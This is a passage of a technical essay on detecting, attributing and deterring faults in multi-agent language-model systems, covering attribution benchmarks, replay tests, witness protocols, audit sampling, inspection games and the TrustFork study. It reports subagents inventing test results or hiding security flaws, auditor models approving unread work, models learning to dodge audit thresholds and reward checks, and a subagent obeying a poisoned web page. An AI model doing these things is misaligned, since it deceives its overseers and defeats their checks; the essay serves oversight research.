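Assigning blame was difficult partly because the logs contained only what the agents wrote, not the prompts and messages they received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that in at least 21% of the Who&When cases, a developer couldn't reliably assign blame from such logs. They built a benchmark, TraceElephant, from 220 failures in three agent systems, and recorded the inputs as well. An agent that could search the full record identified the agent responsible for the failure in 65.9% of cases and the step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and the description of the system, the figures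 fell to 54% and 17%. Letting the searching agent rerun the system from a suspicious step raised the step score to 33.3%.

In these tests, the judge also knew the correct answer to the original task. Without that answer, which P usually wouldn't have, the version that could rerun the system scored 60.6% and 27.6%.

Other researchers create failures whose cause they know. *Who&When Pro* (2026) replays the start of a successful run exactly, then inserts one error and lets the run fail. This method produced 12,326 labelled failures. *AgenTracer* (2026) also inserts faults, and it replays failed runs with changes to find which step caused the failure. The resulting collection is called TracerTraj.

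These collections are large enough to train specialised programs. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) represents a run as two linked graphs, one of steps and one of agents. For each step, the program processes earlier and later steps separately, because the earlier ones help show whether the step was wrong and the later ones show its consequences. On TracerTraj it found the right agent in 81.0% of cases and the right step in 63.3%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a general model that simply read the transcripts, scored 54.3% and 32.7%.

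*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a much simpler method. Its program counts words and fragments of words in each record, and learns by comparing the faulty record with others from the same run. It then picks the highest-scoring record and classifies the type of error from that record alone. This takes about 9 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

| Benchmark | Failures | Method | Right agent | Right step |
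|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Natural | Best method in 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| TraceElephant | Natural | Chen and colleagues, with reruns and the correct answer | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| CatchBench (126 cases from Who&When) | Natural | Duan and colleagues | Not reported | 37.5% |
| TracerTraj | Inserted, or labelled by replay | Jiang and colleagues | 81.0% | 63.3% |
| Who&When Pro | Inserted | Duan and colleagues | 85.1% | 88.5% |

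The high scores come from the benchmarks with artificial failures. When Duan and colleagues trained and tested their program on TraceElephant, it found the right step in only 27.1% of cases, and Jiang and colleagues' program found it in 18.8%. Inserted errors may be easier to find because they look different from the text around them. Duan and colleagues' program still found 86.8% of the inserted errors after they masked the content words, which suggests that it relies partly on the form of a record rather than on what the agent did wrong.

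The program also needs to have seen similar systems before. On agent frameworks that were missing from its training data, it found the right step in 49.0% of runs overall, while a rule that always blamed the last step scored 49.4%. (With each framework counted equally, the program scored 55.0%.)

There may also be no single right answer about which step caused a failure. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked every faulty step in 289 runs, and they differed in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, an analyst who expected the agents to start with a web search blamed the step where they started writing code, while another found that approach acceptable and blamed a different step. The researchers argue that models score badly on earlier benchmarks mainly because those benchmarks accept only one expert's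 answer. When they sampled several answers from a model, the answers covered much of the range of the experts' opinions.

That makes the models look somewhat better, but it doesn't help P decide whether to blame A or M. A more accurate model won't settle which agent is at fault if experts disagree about it.

### Why a judgement of blame is weaker than evidence

A model reading a transcript can see the order of events, but not which event caused the failure. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that anyone who blames a failure on part of an agent's history should test the claim by changing that part and running the agent again.

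Suppose B reads a planted comment saying that the security team has approved the payments module, and leaves a flaw out of its report. A judge will probably attribute the omission to the comment. To test this, P restores B to the moment before it read the comment and runs it ten times with the comment and ten times without it. If B omits the flaw nine times with the comment and twice without it, the comment probably made the difference. If B omits it nine times either way, the judge's plausible explanation was wrong.

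Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe several ways to change a history: repairing an error in it, inserting a new one, replacing a passage with harmless text of the same length, or attributing the same words to a different source. In an experiment they cite, models openly corrected a false claim 23–93 percentage points more often when it appeared as a message from a user or tool than when it appeared as their own earlier thought. A parent may therefore catch a mistake in a subagent's report that it would have missed in its own reasoning.

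Another cited experiment changed the environment instead. Agents fixing a series of bugs in the same software solved 58.9% of them when each bug started from correctly repaired code, but only 36.5% when they inherited the results of earlier fixes. The inherited code accounted for 48% of the later failures. A judge who read only the transcript of a late failure could easily have blamed the agent for damage that existed before it started.

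Such tests depend on restoring the agent's situation accurately. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment with unreliable tools, using a fixed program in place of a language model. Copies restored from the same state always agreed, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the current position of the random number generator, so every copy was wrong in the same way. Saving that position made the copies match the original run in all 24 states. P should therefore compare at least one unchanged rerun with the original run before drawing conclusions from the changed ones.

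When a model runs on somebody else's servers, P may be unable to repeat a run exactly. P then has to run each version many times and compare how often the failure occurs, which costs much more than asking a judge. The expense is probably one reason few researchers test failures this way. Among 41 papers on agent failures, Pakhomov and Nijkamp found at most three that restored an agent partway through a run and let the same agent continue.

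A judge's verdict can also depend on the convention for assigning blame. Chen and colleagues blame the step at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later agent had the job of catching a mistake and missed it, they blame that agent rather than the one that made it. Suppose A invents its test results, and M is told to check the receipt but doesn't. Under this convention, M is to blame. The signed records prove that both agents broke their instructions, whichever one is blamed.

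Judges can have systematic biases too. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2026) tested models that decided whether a failed programming task was the agent's fault or the task's. The best one, which could run code and tests in a sandbox, had an agreement score of 0.83 with human experts, compared with 0.93 between the experts themselves (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Weaker models too often attributed the agent's failures to the task. If P used one of these as its judge, it might keep rewriting B's instructions when B itself was at fault.

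Evidence has none of these problems, but it can only be used to settle a narrower question. Signed reports can prove that M misreported, but not why. If the release fails even though every agent followed its instructions, there may be no fault to prove, and only a judgement can suggest what to change.

P can use the judge to decide where to look. On CatchBench, the three steps that Duan and colleagues' program ranked highest included the faulty one in 77.8% of cases. P could check the signed records for those three steps first.

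### Marks in the text when the logs are gone

If the logs are gone, P can fall back on the hidden marks that Nian and colleagues add to agents' text.

The auditor uses each agent's secret key to calculate *x*ⱼ(*a*), which measures how well the token at position *j* fits the pattern of agent *a*. A single token reveals very little, so the auditor averages over a window of *w* tokens starting at position *t*:

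*f*(*t*, *a*) = (1/*w*) Σ *x*ⱼ(*a*), for *j* from *t* to *t* + *w* − 1

The agent with the highest average is the likely author. The auditor also tracks that agent's lead over the runner-up, which shrinks near a change of author because the window contains text from both agents. The auditor keeps a running total of the lead's deviations from its average and marks a boundary where the total is furthest from zero, if the total there is large enough.

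Agents' accuracy on arithmetic and school maths problems didn't differ significantly with and without the marks. The method also recovered most of the order in which agents took over from one another. It scored 0.91–0.95 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, compared with at most 0.83 for the best alternative.

But this is only the order of the passages in the final text. If B's paragraph follows A's, the marks don't show whether A delegated to B, M delegated to both, or M merely pasted their reports together. An agent that influenced the result but wrote none of the surviving text leaves no mark.

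The marks also helped somewhat to identify the agent at fault when Nian and colleagues kept the agents' names in the transcripts but shuffled or merged the message boundaries. Accuracy was 35–37% with the marks and 25–34% without them.

Because the auditor needs the agents' secret keys, anyone who can check A's mark could also write a false report that carries it. A mark can help P work out whom to ask for a signed record, but it can't replace one.

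## Choosing how much to audit and who does it

Some checks take far more work than others. In the release check, P can store A's signed receipt with almost no effort, but a second security review takes about as much work as the first. P also needs auditors that do their job, but an auditor can skip work as easily as any other subagent.

### Message costs without a trusted party

Haeberlen and Kuznetsov worked out how many messages fault detection takes when the correct agents don't know whom to trust. They count the messages that correct agents must send in the worst case for each message of the original work. In the table, *N* is the number of agents and *f* is the largest number that may be faulty.

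| What the correct agents have to detect | Messages per original message | With *N* = 11 and *f* = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Commission faults | *f* + 2 | 8 |
| Omission faults | 3*f* + 4 | 22 |
| Omission faults, with all correct agents agreeing on the suspects | (*N* − 1)² | 100 |

All three formulas assume that *f* + 2 is less than *N*. The quadratic one also assumes that *f* is more than (*N* − 1)/2, so the faulty agents may outnumber the correct ones.

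A commission fault may be visible only to an agent that sees two messages together, like the two grants from the overcommitted storage server. Up to *f* checkers may be faulty, so every message must go to its recipient and to the same *f* + 1 checkers, for a total of *f* + 2 messages. Agreement does not raise this total, because one checker with proof can convince every other agent.

With omission faults, a checker that learns of a message can't be sure that the recipient got it. The sender therefore sends a copy to each checker, which forwards it to the recipient and gets a message back. This takes three messages for each of the *f* + 1 checkers, plus the original, for a total of 3*f* + 4.

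Agreeing about omissions takes many messages because a late message can clear a suspect at any time, and all the correct agents then have to revise their verdicts together. Without a correct majority, they may have to relay every piece of evidence to everyone. If most agents are known to be correct, Haeberlen and Kuznetsov suggest having 2*f* + 1 agents do the checking, where *f* is the maximum number of faulty agents, while the rest accept the checkers' majority verdict. With *N* agents in total, this would take about *N*(2*f* + 1) messages, or 55 for eleven agents with at most two faulty.

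A company that trusts its own harness avoids most of this overhead. The harness can be the only checker, since the other *f* checkers are needed only in case some checkers lie. It already carries each message, so it can save a copy to disk and check whether it delivered the original. It also keeps the only list of suspects, so checkers don't have to agree on one. This doesn't help if the harness is compromised, or if C belongs to an outside firm that runs its own harness.

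### How many witnesses each agent needs

In PeerReview, witnesses check each agent, and either the agent or at least one of its witnesses must be correct. If up to 10 of 100 agents may be faulty, each agent needs 10 witnesses, so that the agent and its witnesses form a group of 11 with at least one correct member.

Haeberlen and colleagues calculate how much smaller the witness sets can be if the designers accept a small risk. Suppose a fraction φ of *N* agents is faulty and each agent has ψ randomly chosen witnesses. The chance that all of one agent's witnesses are faulty is φ^ψ. The chance that no agent has such a set is (1 − φ^ψ)^*N*, so to keep the risk of an all-faulty set anywhere in the system at or below ε, the designers need

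1 − (1 − φ^ψ)^*N* ≤ ε

Solving for ψ and rounding up gives

ψ = ⌈ln(1 − (1 − ε)^(1/*N*)) / ln φ⌉

With 100 agents, 10% of them faulty, and an accepted risk of 1%, the number of witnesses needed is 4 instead of 10. Three witnesses would leave a risk of 9.5%. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of agents, so with 10,000 agents it is 6 instead of 1,000.

The formula assumes that agents can't choose their own witnesses. Replacing witnesses from time to time also helps, because a set that happens to be all faulty then doesn't stay in place. The assumption of independence is less safe with language models, because four auditors running on the same model can all miss the same flaw far more often than once in 10,000 times.

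The choice of witnesses depends on who runs the system. Haeberlen and colleagues suggest using dedicated machines when one organisation runs it, and having business partners audit each other when several do. They also suggest that customers audit the services they depend on. P's company could use dedicated audit programs for A, B and M, and exchange witnesses with the firm that runs C.

### How many authenticators to pass on

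Witnesses also pass authenticators to each other to catch an agent that keeps two logs. If every witness of one agent writes to every witness of another, each authenticator requires ψ² messages, most of them redundant. Haeberlen and colleagues therefore let each witness send each message only with probability ξ.

In the worst case, a faulty agent puts just one message in its second log and sends it to an accomplice. The witnesses discover this if any correct witness of the accomplice passes the authenticator to any correct witness of the faulty agent. For a particular pair of witnesses, the chance that both are correct and the message goes out is ξ(1 − φ)². If *m* is the highest acceptable chance of missing the second log, then

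[1 − ξ(1 − φ)²]^(ψ²) ≤ *m*

and therefore

ξ ≥ (1 − *m*^(1/ψ²)) / (1 − φ)²

With four witnesses, 10% faulty agents and *m* = 1%, ξ is about 31%, so the witnesses send about 5 messages instead of 16. The reduction is greater with larger witness sets. Ten witnesses send fewer than 6 messages instead of 100.

This derivation comes from the technical report on PeerReview. The conference paper by Haeberlen and colleagues has 1 − *m* instead of *m*, which can't be right, because the sending rate would then fall to zero as the permitted miss rate falls to zero, when it should rise. In the example above, the sending rate would be 0.08%, and the witnesses would miss the second log 99% of the time.

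Even the correct formula slightly understates the chance of a miss for small witness sets, because it treats the 16 pairs as independent although each witness belongs to four of them. Allowing for this, the chance of a miss in the example is about 1.8%, not 1%.

### What PeerReview cost in practice

Haeberlen and colleagues measured these costs for three applications on 2007 computers. Signatures added about 1.5 milliseconds to each request to a file server. A faster signature scheme would have taken less than a quarter of a millisecond. Neither delay would matter to an agent that takes seconds to respond.

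Replay took more work. With two witnesses per file server, each server's throughput fell to about a third, because it had to repeat the work of two others as well as doing its own. With ψ witnesses per server, throughput falls to 1/(ψ + 1) of its normal level. The servers almost reached their normal speed when requests came in short bursts and audits were postponed. P can postpone audits too, but only for decisions it can still reverse when the results arrive.

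In an email system run on its users' computers, using five witnesses raised average traffic per computer from 18.0 to 80.5 kilobits per second. Audit traffic grows in proportion to ψ, and authenticator traffic in proportion to ψ². Haeberlen and colleagues estimate that, with 10% of computers faulty, the full guarantee would limit the system to about 130 computers on home broadband. With smaller witness sets and sampled authenticators, it could grow beyond 10,000 computers, at a one-in-a-million risk for each shortcut.

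### Auditing a random sample of steps

P can also save work by auditing only some of a subagent's steps. If P audits a random share *r* of them and recognises every bad step it looks at, the chance of catching at least one of *k* bad steps is

1 − (1 − *r*)^*k*

| Share of steps audited | Chance of catching one bad step | Chance of catching at least one of ten | Bad steps needed for a 95% chance |
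|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 299 |
| 5% | 5% | 40.1% | 59 |
| 20% | 20% | 89.3% | 14 |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | 5 |

At a 5% audit rate, P would probably catch a subagent that repeatedly invents results. But if B leaves out a single security flaw, P has a 95% chance of missing it. If the auditor recognises only 80% of the bad steps it checks, a subagent must take 74 bad steps, instead of 59, before P has a 95% chance of catching it.

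The subagent also mustn't know which steps P will audit. P should draw the sample only after the harness has sealed the log or an outside firm has handed over an authenticator for it. Otherwise the firm could alter the log entries for the chosen steps first.

### The release check in tokens

Suppose the four agents in the release check read 165,000 tokens and write 17,000. B accounts for most of this, because it reads 120,000 tokens of source code and writes 10,000 tokens of notes and findings. (These figures are invented, and they count each piece of text once. A harness that resends the whole conversation at every step will process more, unless it can reuse earlier computations.)

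The last column below counts each written token as four read tokens, in line with the reading speeds that Karvonen and colleagues give. By this count, the original check takes as much work as reading 233,000 tokens.

| Check | Extra tokens read | Extra tokens written | Extra model work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log every message and tool call | 0 | 0 | None |
| Rerun A's 412 tests | 0 | 0 | None |
| Have D review three of B's sixty files | 6,000 | 500 | 3% |
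| Have D review all sixty files | 120,000 | 10,000 | 69% |
| Replay all four agents, token by token | 182,000 | 0 | 78% |
| Run the whole check a second time | 165,000 | 17,000 | 100% |

The complete log would fit in about a megabyte, and rerunning the tests takes only machine time, so P has little reason to limit either.

A full replay takes more compute here than a second security review, because these agents read far more than they write and a verifier has to read all of it again. Unlike the review, a replay also can't find a flaw that B missed. The second review is therefore a better use of compute unless P has reason to doubt the provider.

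If P doubts the provider, it can replay part of a transcript, since a few thousand tokens are often enough to reveal that the provider used a cheaper model. Replaying the early part takes the least compute, because checking any token means processing everything before it.

### Auditors who skip the work

PeerReview relies on correct witnesses to carry out audits, but replaying another computer's log uses computing power and brings the witness no benefit. *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Martin, Aiyer and colleagues) distinguishes broken or malicious computers from "rational" ones, which break the rules only when their owners benefit. A rational witness might save computing power by approving every log without reading it.

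Diarra, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues (2014), in *FullReview*, point out that PeerReview can't cope with such witnesses. Their own protocol builds in incentives, and they prove that following it is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no participant can gain by being the only one to deviate. In tests on a streaming network and an anonymous communication network, it detected faults among selfish participants at a small extra cost over PeerReview. (The 2007 paper uses the name FullReview for something else, its sketch of a system with a trusted intermediary.)

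Without such incentives, agents can end up faking both the work and the audits. *Rationally Analyzing Shelby* (2025) studies a storage network whose members audit each other. If nobody checks the audit reports, the only equilibrium in which members don't randomise is one where nobody stores or audits anything and everyone reports that every audit passed. Occasional expensive checks of the audits, with suitable rewards and penalties, make honest work the better choice.

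Auditors should also be unable to predict when somebody will check them. Decouchant (2016) describes AcTinG, a protocol in which members of a file-sharing network keep secure logs and audit each other at unpredictable times that everyone can verify afterwards.

When faults are rare, an auditor can approve work without reading it and nearly always be right, a problem called the verifier's dilemma. *BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design* (Reynouard, Gorelkina and Laraki, 2024) restores honest checking by combining fines with deliberate errors, so that an auditor always has something to find.

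P can do the same with planted errors. If one report in ten contains a planted error and D approves twenty reports unread, P has an 88% chance of catching D. An even simpler test is to check the harness's record of which files D opened.

Both methods work regardless of why an auditor skipped work, which matters because language models don't skip audits to save money. The reviewers in Smyth and colleagues' experiments left files unread although they had nothing obvious to gain, and a fine might not have changed that. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) proposes paying auditors of add-on skills for agents when they vote truthfully and taking part of their deposit when they don't. Honest auditors came out ahead over 600 simulated rounds, but the simulation doesn't test whether a real model would audit more carefully because someone's deposit was at stake.

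P can't add auditors of auditors forever, so it has to rely on something it doesn't audit, such as a person or a short program in the harness.

### Whether audits deter a language model

Audits of people work partly by deterrence. Haeberlen and colleagues expected PeerReview to work this way too, because the threat of exclusion might discourage participants from taking without giving. They tested this in a video-streaming network whose members had to forward data to each other. When one member refused to forward anything, PeerReview exposed it and the others stopped sending it video. A member could instead forward data only when challenged, but it then had to send more traffic than an honest member did.

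Economists study this kind of situation as an inspection game. An offender gains something by breaking a rule but pays a penalty if an inspector looks. The inspector pays for each inspection and gets a reward for each violation it finds. If the inspector always looks, nobody cheats, and looking becomes a waste of money. If it never looks, everybody cheats, and looking becomes worthwhile. The only equilibrium is one where both sides act randomly, at rates that leave the other side indifferent. As *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) sets out, these rates are

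- inspection rate = offender's gain / penalty
- violation rate = cost of an inspection / inspector's reward

Suppose the offender gains 1 by cheating and faces a penalty of 20 if caught, while the inspector loses 1 per inspection and gains 10 for catching a violation. The inspector then inspects 5% of the time and the offender cheats 10% of the time. Doubling the penalty halves the inspection rate to 2.5%, but the offender still cheats 10% of the time, because the penalty doesn't appear in the formula for violations.

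Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, find the same pattern in a game between a solver model and an auditor model that train together. Harsher penalties make the solver behave better, which gives the auditor less incentive to check. The researchers therefore keep adjusting both models' rewards during training. With Qwen2.5-7B, this reduced made-up answers on programming problems by up to 52%.

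P has an advantage over the inspector in this game because it can commit to an audit plan in advance. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) shows that if an inspector with a limited number of visits can commit to a random plan, the other side obeys the rules as long as any visits remain. A program in the harness can commit P to such a plan by randomly sampling 5% of steps, however long it has been since the last fault. A parent model that decides for itself when to audit might stop after a hundred clean reports.

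But the offender must still have enough to lose. In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), an agent gains *V* if a false report gets through and loses *L* if an audit catches it. Leaving aside any difference in the effort of writing true and false reports, honesty pays when

chance of detection ≥ *V* / (*V* + *L*)

At a 5% chance of detection, the loss has to be at least 19 times the gain.

It is hard to say what *L* would be for B. B's session ends when it delivers its report, so P can only reject the report or stop using the model after the session is over. B may not be weighing gains against losses, especially if it omitted the flaw because it lost track of its notes. The case for deterring the people involved is much stronger. The firm that runs C can lose a customer, so it has a reason not to substitute a cheaper model.

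Audits can also change a model through training. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" only in this sense, to mean a training signal that makes a behaviour more likely, whether or not the model reasons about rewards. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested such audits on models with one to two billion parameters. The models were trained on scores from an imperfect reward model, which they could learn to exploit. Audits of a random share of answers replaced this score with a more accurate one and subtracted a penalty if the original score was much too high.

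Frequent audits with small fines worked better than rare audits with large ones. Raising the audit rate from 2% to 20% while keeping the average fine the same improved the models' win rate, as judged by other models, by about 4 percentage points. Rare, severe audits hardly beat having none. This differs from the simplest theory of deterrence, which predicts that a fine of 10 on 2% of answers works as well as a fine of 1 on 20%, since the average fine is the same. Deterrence may not explain all of the improvement, because frequent audits also give the model accurate scores more often.

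Wang and colleagues also tried auditing every answer that a fixed rule flagged as suspicious. This was no more effective per audit than random selection. Slightly more answers than expected fell just below the audit threshold, which suggests that the models were learning to avoid the rule. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning had a similar effect.

A model might also react to audits within a single long session, without any training. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models repeatedly reported which factors lay behind a decision and got feedback after each round. They left out more factors when the chance of an audit depended on what they reported than when it didn't. The researchers treat this as evidence of the effect's direction only. Still, if P checks B's work more closely whenever B lists many suspicions, it may give B a reason to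 list fewer. P can reduce the problem by always auditing a fixed share of the work, whatever the report contains.

### Setting the rate without relying on deterrence

If audits don't deter B, a 5% audit leaves about 95% of its bad steps in place. P should then judge an audit by the faults it catches. An audit is worth its cost if

chance that the step is bad × chance that the audit notices × damage avoided > cost of the audit

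Suppose auditing a step takes 2,000 tokens, one step in 200 is bad and the auditor notices 80% of bad steps. The audit is worthwhile if an unnoticed bad step would do more than 500,000 tokens' worth of damage. By this rule, P should audit either every step of a given kind or none of them, because each audit uses the same number of tokens and has the same expected benefit.

Random samples are still useful for estimating how often steps are bad. If P audits 59 randomly chosen steps and finds nothing wrong, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the steps are bad, provided its auditor is reliable.

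In the release check, a security flaw could expose customers' data, so a second review of all sixty files is probably worth 69% more work. If that is too much work, D can read every file that handles payments, passwords or personal data, plus a random sample of the rest. P could infer very little about the other files from three clean ones in that sample.

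## Acting on suspicion and on proof

After an audit, P must decide whether to ship the release and what to do about the agent whose work looks wrong. P can hold the release on weak evidence, because an hour's delay usually does little harm. Wrongly dropping an agent, or the firm that supplies it, does more harm, so P needs stronger evidence for that.

### Three verdicts

In PeerReview, each computer's detector gives every other computer one of three verdicts.

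| Verdict | Grounds | Response | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | No proof of a fault and no overdue answer | Work with it as usual | Until evidence arrives |
| Suspected | An answer is overdue | Stop working with it and keep asking for the answer | Until it answers |
| Exposed | There is proof of a fault | Exclude it and show others the proof | Permanently |

"Trusted" is the default, so it says little about honesty. B remains trusted after hiding a security flaw if nobody has evidence against it.

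Haeberlen and colleagues let computers delete log entries after some months to save space. A computer that has been exposed stays exposed after the deletion, because anyone can check the proof without the deleted entries. A suspicion can lapse when the log entries behind it are deleted, but a faulty computer would have to stay silent for months to benefit. A human operator can also look for computers that have been under suspicion for a long time and cancel their keys.

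### Challenging an agent that never replies

In the fourth run of the release check, C never replies. Suppose M has sent C the assignment and received no acknowledgement. PeerReview would handle this as follows:

1. M marks C as suspected and sends a challenge to C's witnesses. The challenge contains the assignment and M's authenticator for it, which shows the witnesses that a correct C would be able to acknowledge it.
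2. The witnesses forward the challenge to C. If C never received the assignment, it can accept it now. If C acknowledged it earlier, it sends the same acknowledgement again.
3. If C doesn't answer, the witnesses suspect it too. Other agents regularly collect open challenges from the witnesses, so every correct agent eventually suspects C.
4. Correct agents stop working with C. If C contacts one of them, that agent sends it the open challenges, and C becomes trusted again once it has answered them all.

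Going through the witnesses protects C from a false accusation. If M pretends that C ignored it, C can clear itself by answering the witnesses.

An acknowledgement shows only that C has the assignment. C could acknowledge it and then never check any licences, so P also needs a deadline for the report.

### What a deadline changes

Without a deadline, silence justifies only suspicion, because the reply may still arrive. A deadline gives P a definite fact, such as "no report had arrived by 3 p.m.", but the network may have lost or delayed the report.

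*Accountable Liveness* (Lewis-Pye, Roughgarden and colleagues, 2025) examines when a group of computers can prove which of them caused a missed deadline. In the standard protocols by which computers vote on the order of transactions, proof is possible only if the network is unreliable less than half the time and fewer than half the computers are faulty.

Their basic method counts complaints over many rounds. Suppose five agents, at most two of them faulty, work through ten rounds, and the network is reliable in at least six. In a reliable round, correct agents don't complain about each other, so a correct agent receives at most two complaints, short of a majority. A majority can therefore blame a correct agent in at most four rounds, so any agent that a majority blames in six rounds must be faulty.

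This count never identifies a correct agent as faulty, but it may miss every faulty one. The full method ignores some of the unreliable rounds, and it always identifies at least one faulty agent if the group has made no progress throughout.

C has missed only one deadline, so P can't apply this method. But if P's harness delivered the assignment and then recorded C's process ending without a report, P can still rule out the network. If an outside firm runs C, P's harness can monitor only its own end of the connection, so P should treat C as late without concluding that C is at fault.

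### Agents that ignore only some of the others

An agent can also reply to some agents and ignore others, which *Vigil* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calls selective silence. Suppose B sends its findings to M but not to D, and D complains. Nobody else can tell whether B failed to send D the findings or D is falsely denying that they arrived.

If up to *f* agents may be faulty, *f* complaints could all be lies. Cheng and colleagues prove that, as a result, no protocol can guarantee the conviction of an agent that ignores *f* or fewer correct agents without risking false convictions. At least one of *f* + 1 complaints must come from a correct agent, which is enough to convict if the network loses no messages.

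In one protocol, every agent publishes a signed list of the agents whose votes it received. A program links two agents if each appears on the other's list, then repeatedly removes any agent with too few links. Correct agents are all linked to each other, so they remain. An agent that claims to have received a vote may have to produce it, which prevents a silent agent from gaining links through invented claims. The correct agents accuse every agent the program removed, and an accusation counts only if a majority of all agents make it.

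The researchers tested this with 31 agents, 12 of them faulty, on servers in Beijing and Shanghai. They set the protocol to tolerate an agent's silence towards up to 15 others. It convicted none of the faulty agents when each ignored 15 correct agents, but convicted all 12 when each ignored 16.

Requiring a majority matters because real networks lose messages. In a simulation with 61 agents, 20 of them faulty, and 2% of messages lost, accepting *f* + 1 accusations led to false accusations against 91.2% of the correct agents. Requiring a majority reduced this to 0.002%. But with 5% of messages lost, requiring a majority still led to false accusations against 46.5% of them, so the protocol doesn't treat a single round's accusations as proof to outsiders.

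The proof assumes that agents can't observe each other's connections. Cheng and colleagues point out that a trusted relay removes this limit. P's harness is such a relay if it carries all the messages, because its record shows whether B sent D anything.

### A freeloader in a video network

The video-streaming experiment by Haeberlen and colleagues shows how isolation affects an uncooperative member. They set up three networks, each with one source, 100 clients and two witnesses per client. Every client cooperated in the first network. The second had a reluctant client, which forwarded data only when its witnesses challenged it, and the third had a silent client, which forwarded nothing.

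The other clients cut off the silent client. The reluctant client still received most of the video in time, but it had to answer constant challenges and eventually forward the data anyway, and this extra traffic made the strategy unattractive.

Without PeerReview, either kind of freeloader would have received the whole video without forwarding any of it.

The clients also stopped relying on a suspected or exposed member and looked for another supplier. This half of the response is more useful for P, because P can stop depending on a subagent even if the subagent wants nothing that P can withhold.

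### When the parent ignores the evidence

None of this helps if P receives a warning and ships the work anyway. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* measures how often parent agents ignore such warnings, using a benchmark called TrustFork. Its 1,890 tasks consist of 30 scenarios with 63 variants each. In one scenario, the user asks for an add-on that contains a malicious script.

The parent has four subagents, one of which has secret instructions to ignore the risk, carry out the attack or seek more control. The other three work for the user. The parent can't inspect or change the files itself, so the outcome depends on which subagents it believes and what it lets them do. The researchers tested eight models as parents, each in up to three harnesses, for a total of 16 systems and 27,826 valid runs.

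When another subagent contradicted the risky response, the parent still adopted that response or let the risky subagent act on it in an average of 72.0% of cases, with individual systems ranging from 48.0% to 100.0%. These figures seem to cover a fairly small subset of runs, since the paper counts only 760 in which a subagent kept its authority after a contradiction. The system at 100.0%, which used Kimi-K2.6, had one of the lowest scores for final harm, so a harmless outcome doesn't show that the parent handled the warning well.

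Requiring parents to consult all four subagents, instead of letting them choose whom to consult, cut the adoption of unsafe claims from 63.8% to 33.5%. But the share of tasks in which the risk reached the final state fell by only five percentage points. Under this rule, when one subagent recommended something dangerous, a safer response was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%. Some of the additional responses supported the dangerous advice.

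Sometimes the warning never reaches the parent. In one run, the parent asked one subagent to inspect a software archive and another to install it. A rate limit prevented the inspection report from arriving, and the second subagent installed the malicious archive anyway. The parent then checked only that the files were there. P's harness could prevent this by not shipping until every required report has arrived.

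*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found related problems outside this benchmark. In 156 of 456 runs with communication failures, agents accepted weak reasoning or failed to make good use of strong evidence.

### Misleading labels and three defences

TrustFork also varies the labels that tell the parent which model each subagent runs on. When the labels reversed which subagents appeared to belong to the parent's own model family, the share of tasks in which the parent obtained the risky response rose from 25.9% to 74.6%. Actions changed much less. The risky response determined what was executed in 25.3% of tasks, up from 18.1%. TrustFork attributes these changes to the labels, but in its worked examples the mix of models also changes with the labels, which may explain part of the difference.

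They tested three defences, all with Minimax-M3 as the parent. The table shows the harm score at the end of a run, from 0 to 100, where higher is worse.

| Defence | OpenCode | OpenClaw | Pi | Seconds per task in OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 16.7 | 20.6 | 153 |
| Hide the subagents' identities | 18.1 | 14.4 | 22.1 | 270 |
| Prove that the identities are genuine | 24.1 | 16.9 | 23.4 | 266 |
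| Require a check before each change | 17.3 | 17.7 | 21.6 | 341 |

Hiding identities improved results in 20 of 24 comparisons across eight measures and three harnesses. Parent agents recognised security risks more often, but final harm fell in only one harness. Proving identities increased harm in all three, perhaps because a verified label made a bad report more convincing.

With the last defence, the harness blocked all file changes until the subagent had completed a read-only check. This more than doubled the time per task in OpenCode but hardly affected the final harm. The rule lets the same subagent do the check, though even a separate checker can fail. In another run, a subagent assigned to verify another subagent's work read the same poisoned web page and followed the same instruction to delete a file.

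The language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash produced these scores, and its verdict on whether the risky subagent had kept control matched the human experts' verdict in 92.7% of 96 runs. This agreement is high enough to take the 72.0% figure seriously, but small differences between defences may be noise. The risky subagents also had instructions to behave badly, and none of the parents ran on models from Anthropic or Google. The benchmark therefore can't show how often current systems fail in ordinary use.

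P's developers can avoid relying on P's judgement in the clearest cases. If A's signed report contains "3 failed", the harness can block the release whatever P decides. A program that the parent model can't override could also enforce the exclusion rule from the scout experiment.

### Checking before an action that P can't undo

In TrustFork, the risk reached the final state in 13.4% of tasks when the parent corrected its decision before the first action, and in 56.5% when the correction came later. Once a subagent had completed a dangerous action, the harm remained in 96.1% of cases.

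*Revisable by Design* (2026) explains why late corrections are difficult. Software can always remove a false statement from an agent's context, but it can't always undo what the agent did because of that statement. Reading a file needs no undoing, and some changes can be reversed exactly, but sending customers' data to a stranger can't be.

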